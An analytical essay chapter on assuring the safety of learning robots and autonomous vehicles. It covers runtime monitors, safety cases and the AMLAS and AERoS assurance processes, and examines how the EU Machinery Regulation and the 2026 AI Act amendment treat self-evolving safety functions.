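A fixed-wing drone falls if it stops, so its fallback must keep it moving. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks that keep a machine moving safely for as long as necessary, such as a holding circle for an aircraft or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. A drone flying at 20 m/s with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² follows a circle with a radius of $20^2/5 = 80$ m. The monitor must therefore ensure that an empty circle 160 m across is always within reach, which rules out flying down a street.

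A drone with rotors can hover only while its battery lasts, so the safe set must include energy, just as Hobbs and colleagues' spacecraft example includes fuel. If the landing pad is 600 m away and the drone flies at 10 m/s, it has to turn back with at least 60 s of battery left. That is enough for one drone, but if a storm sends ten back to the same pad and each landing takes 30 s, the last one has to wait four and a half minutes in the air. Each drone's monitor applies a limit that is correct for a drone returning alone, but nobody has checked whether that limit is sufficient when all ten return.

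Warehouse vehicles have a milder form of the problem. The designer can forbid them to enter the area in front of a fire exit unless the far side is free. But if a pedestrian steps out while a vehicle is crossing, it has to stop for her in front of the exit, where stopping is forbidden. No command obeys both limits, so the designer has to decide which one matters more. Here it is easy to decide that the vehicle should stop for the pedestrian and drive on when she has left. The decision can be harder in other cases, such as that of the robotaxis that stood in traffic in Wuhan.

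### Limits that no longer fit

A limit that was right when engineers set it can be wrong by the time it is needed. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues describe this problem in an adaptive neural controller for jet engines. Their earlier design let the controller learn in flight within a fixed envelope that engineers had derived from a hazard analysis.

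One limit of this kind concerns surge, an instability of the airflow that can destroy the engine. Kurd and colleagues require a surge margin of 6.6% in normal flight, but accept 1% if the aircraft is about to collide with another one, because the pilot then needs all the thrust available. A monitor that enforced the 6.6% margin in that situation would protect the engine but could lead to the loss of the aircraft. They add that it is impractical for engineers to work out bounds for controllers with many inputs, and that the engine's several adaptive controllers cannot be treated separately.

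They propose that the system assess its risks during flight and choose new limits accordingly, checking each one first on a detailed model of the engine. Safety then depends on the model, the sensors and the speed of the calculation, so the monitor loses much of the simplicity that made it trustworthy. They describe a framework and acknowledge that much work remains. A simpler option is to prepare a few sets of limits and verify each in advance, along with the rule for switching between them. This covers only emergencies that someone has foreseen, and the switch may be hard to certify, as Rushby found for damaged aircraft.

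### Hazards that no measurement captures

To enforce a limit, an engineer needs a quantity that the machine can measure in time, a value that separates safe from dangerous, and a command that keeps the machine on the safe side. All three are available for collisions. If a vehicle has a tested scanner and sound brakes, the sixth premise is therefore false for collisions, the hazard that worries people most.

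Some other hazards go unchecked only because nothing measures them. A vehicle may carry a drum that leaks a colourless gas, which a gas sensor would detect if somebody thought to fit one. A limit is harder to set when nobody can say where the danger begins. Suppose the routing policy learns to deliver pallets to a packing station in bursts, and the packers hurry, lift badly and hurt their backs. The number of pallets per minute is easy to measure, but the rate at which injuries start varies between people and over a shift. The owner could cap deliveries at a rate that suits everyone, if she can accept the lost output.

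In the hardest cases, no command to the machine would help. After a year among vehicles that always stop, people may step into the aisle without looking, even when the approaching machine is a hired forklift with a human driver and no monitor. They developed this habit because every monitor in the fleet worked perfectly. No speed, distance or force measured on any of the fifty vehicles would show when the habit becomes dangerous.

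The sixth premise is true for such a hazard. But the argument's conclusion also requires foresight, testing and proof to all fail for that same hazard, which is doubtful here. A safety engineer who has worked around automatic doors or guided trucks could predict the habit. An observer in the aisle could also detect it within a few weeks by counting how many people look before they step out, because the habit becomes common long before accidents do.

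## Safety cases and European law on self-evolving machinery

The warehouse owner has one piece of evidence in the count of how many people look before they step into the aisle. She may also have a speed cap, a proof about stopping distances and thousands of simulated trips. None of these shows on its own that the fleet is safe, but she still has to decide whether to let it run.

She can combine this evidence in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Wilkinson and colleagues recommended for adaptive aircraft controllers. A safety case starts from a claim, such as "on dry floors in the north hall, the fifty vehicles together hit and injure someone less than once in twenty years". The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones, each of which needs evidence, and explains why they are enough to support it.

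| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is at rest before a person reaches it | Proof for speeds up to 1.65 m/s, and a braking test every morning | Someone running, or a scanner that sees less than 5 m |
| The stopping function of one vehicle fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours | Failure data for its components | A design fault, which failure data do not measure |
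| Learning cannot change the stopping function | Separate hardware, and inspection of its connections | An update that lets the routing policy alter the speed cap |
| People come into view at the distances the proof assumes | Measured sight lines, and weekly counts in the aisles | A gap between racks where someone can step out a metre ahead |

The argument connects these claims by arithmetic. Fifty vehicles, each with a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, together have one such failure every 200,000 hours on average, or about every 23 years, and not every failure injures someone. A blocked fire exit is a different hazard and needs its own claims.

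All four claims have to be true. If the engineer is 95% confident in each and her doubts are independent, she can be only 81% confident in all four together ($0.95^4$). If she doesn't know how the doubts are related, she can count on no more than 80%, because four separate doubts of 5% may add up to 20%. To reach 95% overall then, she needs to be almost 99% confident in each claim.

The owner can often turn a weak claim into a condition of use. If she has little evidence about how people will behave after a year, she can approve the fleet for three months, repeat the counts every week, and lower the speed cap if more people step out without looking.

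### The objection about confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want the fleet to run, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.

Suppose a safe controller always passes a week of trials, while an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. If an engineer thinks the controller is as likely to be safe as not, one pass raises her confidence that it is safe to 77%. But if she runs ten different weeks of trials and reports only the best, an unsafe controller has a 97% chance of giving her at least one pass to report. A reader who knew this should be only 51% confident that the controller is safe, but the safety case looks the same whether she ran one week of trials or ten.

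Defenders of safety cases reply that someone filling in a checklist can be just as biased, and that a written argument at least lets a critic see which step to attack. The last column of the table helps counter bias if someone other than the author fills it in. The manufacturer can also publish a list of trials before running them, so that critics can spot a missing result.

This is a good defence of the format, but it depends on a capable critic who is free to reject the case. An owner can test her reviewers by planting errors for them to find, as she would to test a search for failures.

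### AERoS and AMLAS

The safety case format doesn't specify what to include for a learned controller or a group of robots. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides guidance for learned components. Engineers collect evidence in six stages as they develop the component. The guidance covers offline supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples before deployment.

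In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted this guidance to robot swarms. They kept the six stages but treated emergence, rather than learning, as the source of the difficulty. They argue that existing robot standards address the safety of individual robots but not swarm-level hazards. Their example is a swarm that stores and returns jackets in a public cloakroom.

1. Scoping: engineers describe the swarm, its surroundings and the group behaviour they want. They identify hazards such as a blocked path and assign safety requirements to the swarm as a whole.
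2. Requirements: they turn these into measurable limits and check that the limits make sense.
3. Data: they specify which conditions the trials must cover and what each robot can know. A cloakroom robot receives data only from robots within 5 m.
4. Model: they develop the rules for individual robots that should produce the group behaviour.
5. Verification: they check the group behaviour against the requirements.
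6. Deployment: they bring the swarm into its real setting.

At each stage, engineers fill in part of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to evidence. The six parts together form the safety case.

The second stage is the most concrete. Robots must stay below 0.5 m/s within 2 m of a trained worker, and below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a member of the public. Fewer than 10% of the swarm may stand still outside the delivery area at any time. Other limits apply to a damaged swarm. For example, hard collisions must rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. These limits for a damaged swarm are useful because they require engineers to decide in advance how much worse the swarm may perform when some robots fail.

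The cloakroom swarm's collision limits would not be suitable for a warehouse. They allow fewer than one collision above 0.5 m/s on a day without faults and fewer than two on a day with them. At 0.5 m/s, a 3 kg robot carrying a 2 kg load has about 0.6 J of kinetic energy, while a vehicle and pallet weighing 1,000 kg together have 125 J.

An expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues tested all but one in a simulation of their 4 m by 4 m laboratory. The untested requirement allows the swarm to work only where people carry devices that transmit their location to the robots. An assessor should look closely at this requirement, because the robots need people's locations to slow down for them. The events in the example have up to 10,000 guests, some of whom will probably leave the device in a jacket they have taken off.

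Neither process covers the whole warehouse fleet. AMLAS deals with learning that ends before use, and AERoS concentrates on interaction between robots. An engineer could combine them for controllers that no longer learn, but if a routing policy keeps learning, the safety case would need further claims about what may change and who checks it.

### One swarm examined in four ways

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, some of the same researchers later tried to strengthen the evidence for the cloakroom by combining a formal model in PRISM, a simple simulator, a detailed simulator and trials with real robots. Five robots searched a 3.7 m by 3.7 m arena for three carriers and brought them to a delivery area. No robot was allowed to enter a zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time could be in the 50 cm strip around it.

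Agreement among the four methods adds confidence only to the extent that they don't share mistakes. The formal model's probabilities came from the simulations, so an error in a simulator would also affect the formal result. The detailed simulator and the real robots ran the same code, so comparing them is a good way to test the simulated physics but a poor way to find faults in the code.

The methods can also give different results because they model the environment differently. In the simple simulator, robots recognise every object correctly and a carrier vanishes once a robot has delivered it. In the detailed one, delivered carriers stay on the floor, where they can get in the way. A proof based on the simple simulator may therefore indicate that robots keep moving when real ones would get stuck. The researchers used the simple simulator to collect data on stationary robots and the detailed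 one to collect data for the fire-exit rule.

Preparing the data for the formal model can also hide events. The researchers sampled the simple simulator once a second, so a robot at its top speed of 2 m/s could drive half a metre into the forbidden zone and out again between two samples. This hardly matters for a blocked exit, since a robot that leaves within half a second blocks nobody, but half a second could be decisive in a collision.

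The number of trials limits what the simulations can show. The team ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds in the simple simulator and ten in the detailed one. Even if no robot had broken the fire-exit rule, the 95% upper limit on the share of trials with a violation would be 0.3% for the simple simulator and 26% for the detailed one. A rate of 0.3% would still allow about one violation every 18 hours.

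When two methods disagree, the engineer should find out why before changing either. If she adjusts the simulator until it matches ten trials with real robots, the match is no longer independent evidence.

### What the Machinery Regulation covers

An owner can decide for herself whether a safety case convinces her, but a manufacturer who sells machines in the EU must also meet legal requirements. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will set these requirements, replacing the Machinery Directive of 2006. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, still gives the date as 14 January, which a later correction changed.

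Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, compile technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the machine's compliance with the law. The quotations from the Regulation below come from the EU's consolidated text of 29 May 2026, which has no legal force of its own.

The Regulation does not apply to:

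- road vehicles and their trailers that fall under EU vehicle approval rules, although it does cover machinery mounted on them;
- most means of transport by air, water and rail, and agricultural tractors under their own approval rules;
- weapons, and machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes";
- machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories;
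- certain other products, such as fairground equipment and some machinery for nuclear installations.

The driverless taxis that stopped in Wuhan and San Francisco would therefore be outside its scope even if they drove in Europe, and so would cars with adaptive cruise control. The laboratory exclusion would cover many of the evolved robots built by researchers. The warehouse vehicles are within its scope.

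The argument's first premise is that a machine must be shown to be safe before it is deployed. European law is less absolute. Its safety requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art makes some of their objectives unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to them as possible. This exception leaves some room for judgement, but it does not generally permit manufacturers to sell unproven machines.

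### Who checks a learned safety function

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself. Six categories always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. Two of these categories involve machine learning:

- safety components sold separately, "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions";
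- machinery with built-in systems of the same kind, "in respect only of those systems".

The manufacturer can have the notified body examine a specimen of the design, approve and monitor its quality system, or check each unit individually.

Both categories apply only to systems that perform a safety function. If evolved steering and learned routing control the vehicle's ordinary movements and a conventional scanner stops it, neither the steering nor the routing triggers the third-party assessment, and the notified body might never see the 200 weights. If a learned network decides when to brake for people, the manufacturer may need a notified body to assess that braking system, but not the rest of the vehicle.

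This gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the stopping function, which many engineers already recommend. But nobody outside the company has to check a routing policy that sends pallets in bursts and makes the packers hurry. If the manufacturer can foresee that hazard, it must still include it in its own risk assessment.

The European Commission can move a category to a less strict list if the reasons for treating it strictly no longer apply. These reasons can include a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology. On the less strict list, a manufacturer can assess its own product if it follows EU-recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

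### Behaviour that changes after sale

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the risk assessment to include hazards that may appear later in a machine's life, if they are foreseeable at the time of sale "as an intended evolution of its fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". For the warehouse, these hazards would include those from vehicles choosing new aisles as traffic changes.

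The words "foreseeable" and "intended" limit this duty considerably. If a controller learns something that nobody intended or foresaw, the manufacturer can argue that the duty did not apply. This is a weakness if the third premise, that foresight fails, is true of the machine.

A second rule depends less on foresight. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function during the risk assessment. It must also prevent changes to settings or rules by the machine or its operators, including during the machine's learning phase, "where such modifications could lead to hazardous situations". The control system of a self-evolving machine must also not cause the machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space".

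A vehicle may not use a learned estimate of braking strength to decide when to stop unless something else prevents the danger, because such estimates can drift. Updates to the routing table are easier to justify, because a separate monitor enforces the speed cap whichever aisle the vehicle takes.

The text sets no probability threshold for "could". A very strict reading would rule out nearly all learning near people, since almost any change might contribute to an accident. A manufacturer who can show that a fixed limit holds whatever the controller learns is in a much stronger position than one who relies on tests of the controller.

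Several other duties matter for a controller that nobody can explain:

- The machine must record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the manufacturer must ensure that these data remain available for a year.
- A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years.
- Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why".
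- Authorities can request the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance.

The Regulation defines source code as something "unambiguous and understandable to humans". An authority that asks for the logic of the evolved steering controller would receive 200 numbers, perhaps with the program that multiplies them. The manufacturer could easily make the vehicle indicate that it is about to turn left, but would struggle to make it display the reason for the turn.

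Software updates can also change who is responsible. An owner who substantially modifies a vehicle takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates enough danger to require new protective devices and changes to the safety controls. The manufacturer's planned updates and the routine learning it planned don't qualify, so it stays responsible for both. This seems right, since it designed the learning rule.

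### Linked machines, stopping and lost connections

The risk assessment must also cover interactions between machines that are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". Fifty vehicles under one traffic system fit this description. Two fleets from different manufacturers that only share an aisle probably do not, although their vehicles may steer into each other. If the owner connects both fleets to one traffic system, she may have built a new assembly for her own use and legally become its manufacturer.

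The safety-related controls must apply consistently to the whole assembly. Where machines work together, a stop control must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if left running. For example, when someone stops a vehicle at a packing station, the conveyor that loads it may have to stop too. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", so the designer has to consider where the vehicles will stop, because stopping all fifty at once could leave several in front of fire exits.

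A lost or restored connection must not lead to a hazardous situation either. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it receives that command. Vehicles that enter a junction whenever they receive no radio message would break the rule on connections. Waiting would comply unless it puts someone in danger.

These rules cover many of the ways a disturbance can spread through a network. They do not specify how much a line of vehicles may amplify a change in speed, or how many learning vehicles may correct the same error. The manufacturer has to recognise these effects in the risk assessment, which requires tests or calculations for the whole fleet.

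### Two readings of "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving behaviour", and people read the term in two ways. The narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning in service, while the broad reading covers any system whose behaviour comes from training, even if nobody changes it afterwards.

The wording gives the narrow reading some support. "Self-evolving" suggests that the machine's behaviour changes by itself, and the risk-assessment duty refers to how that behaviour evolves over the machine's life. If the term covered every trained model, it would add almost nothing to the words "using machine learning approaches". The requirements that Steijn and colleagues proposed in 2018 made a similar distinction.

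Supporters of the broad reading can argue from the rule's purpose, because freezing a network does not make its weights easier to understand, and an assessor still faces much the same uncertainty about untested situations. The word "partially" may also extend the term to systems that learned only before delivery. In a position paper, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reads the list broadly. It describes machinery that uses AI for a safety function as high-risk and does not mention learning in service.

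The choice matters most for a frozen controller with a safety function:

| Design | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen evolved steering, with a separate conventional stopping function | No notified body needed | No notified body needed |
| Frozen evolved network, built into the vehicle, that decides when to brake for people | No notified body needed | Notified body needed |
| The same network, retrained by the manufacturer every three months and frozen in between | Probably no notified body needed | Notified body needed |
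| A braking network that keeps learning on the vehicle | Notified body needed | Notified body needed |

On the narrow reading, a controller produced by evolution may therefore not count as "self-evolving". There is some doubt even on the broad reading, because the law refers to machine learning and evolutionary search is not always classed as machine learning. An annex that the EU added to its AI Act in 2026 lists codes for assessment bodies, and it puts systems based on "search and optimisation" in a different group from machine learning. This is weak evidence about a neural network whose weights came from a search, because the list was written for a different law and probably describes systems that search while they run.

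The broad reading seems better for safety, because a braking network can miss a pedestrian no matter when it stopped learning. The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. Until a court or the legislator settles the question, a cautious manufacturer of a frozen braking network would go to a notified body.

### The 2026 amendment

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, with its own duties for high-risk systems. Machinery with an AI safety component would have come under both laws. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly.

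The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the member states' governments. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, quality management and monitoring after sale. Parliament and the Council of ministers have two months to object and can extend this by another two, so the Commission should send them the text by early April 2028.

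The AI Act still determines which systems are high-risk. An AI safety component counts as high-risk if the product it belongs to requires third-party assessment. Whether a learned braking system in a warehouse vehicle is high-risk therefore depends on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving". If a frozen network doesn't need assessment by a notified body, it may also be exempt from the new requirements the Commission has to write.

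According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* notes that they cover safety components under the Machinery Regulation. The guidelines could make the authorities' approach more consistent, but they cannot change the wording of the law.

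### Industry's case and the unions' objection

Industry mainly argues that applying two laws to one machine duplicates work. A manufacturer might have to assess a person-detection system under the AI Act and then assess the complete vehicle, including that system, under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French body that works on occupational risks in Europe, explains that a single manufacturer should now, in principle, need only one assessment. Machinery rules may also suit the product better, since engineers already use them to analyse brakes, guards and emergency stops.

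Manufacturers' associations had also asked to postpone the notified-body assessment of machinery that uses AI, partly because they expected standards to be ready too late. ETUC opposed this, arguing that a delay would cause more uncertainty and probably lead to non-compliant machines. The amendment left the Machinery Regulation's starting date unchanged.

The unions also object to the move itself. ETUC's article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Social Europe, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the driver has to brake. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicated work, and that replacing its rules with requirements nobody has seen creates a gap until August 2028.

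The complaint about a gap is only partly right. The amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then anyway. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require records of safety-related decisions, which should help in a case like the forklift's if its braking counts as self-evolving. But the regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data, and a record of decisions may not show that the network was trained on too few examples of people stepping out from behind boxes.

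The unions' stronger argument concerns delay by the Commission. Under the old arrangement, the AI Act's duties would have started automatically on their date. The corresponding duties for machinery now depend on a further legal act by the Commission, and if that act is delayed or incomplete, nothing in the AI Act fills the gap. ETUC therefore wants a timetable with intermediate steps, and wants unions and safety experts to be involved.

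ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could leave systems such as AI-supported braking outside the rules. Under the AI Act's definition, as amended in 2026, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Emergency braking clearly meets this test, but features that only improve convenience or performance do not. The definition also still includes components whose failure endangers people, whatever their purpose, so the current wording is less worrying than a future change might be.

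### Delegated acts and standards

The content of the new requirements was still undecided in August 2026. ETUC wrote on 10 August that nobody yet knew precisely how each relevant duty would appear in the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP said the effect of the change would depend on what the delegated acts contain.

A machine that meets a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. EUROGIP reported on 6 August that no harmonised standards for AI were available under the Machinery Regulation. ISO 13849-1 does not make up for their absence.

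The European Union's 2026 amendment lets manufacturers of high-risk systems rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act until the machinery standards exist. But manufacturers can't rely on the AI Act standards before they are finished, and the amendment's introduction cites delays in preparing them as a reason for postponing the AI Act's duties.

Unless suitable standards are published first, a manufacturer who wants to sell a self-learning braking system in January 2027 will have to show a notified body directly that the system meets the Regulation's requirements. The manufacturer and the notified body will need to agree on what evidence is sufficient, much as they would for a safety case.
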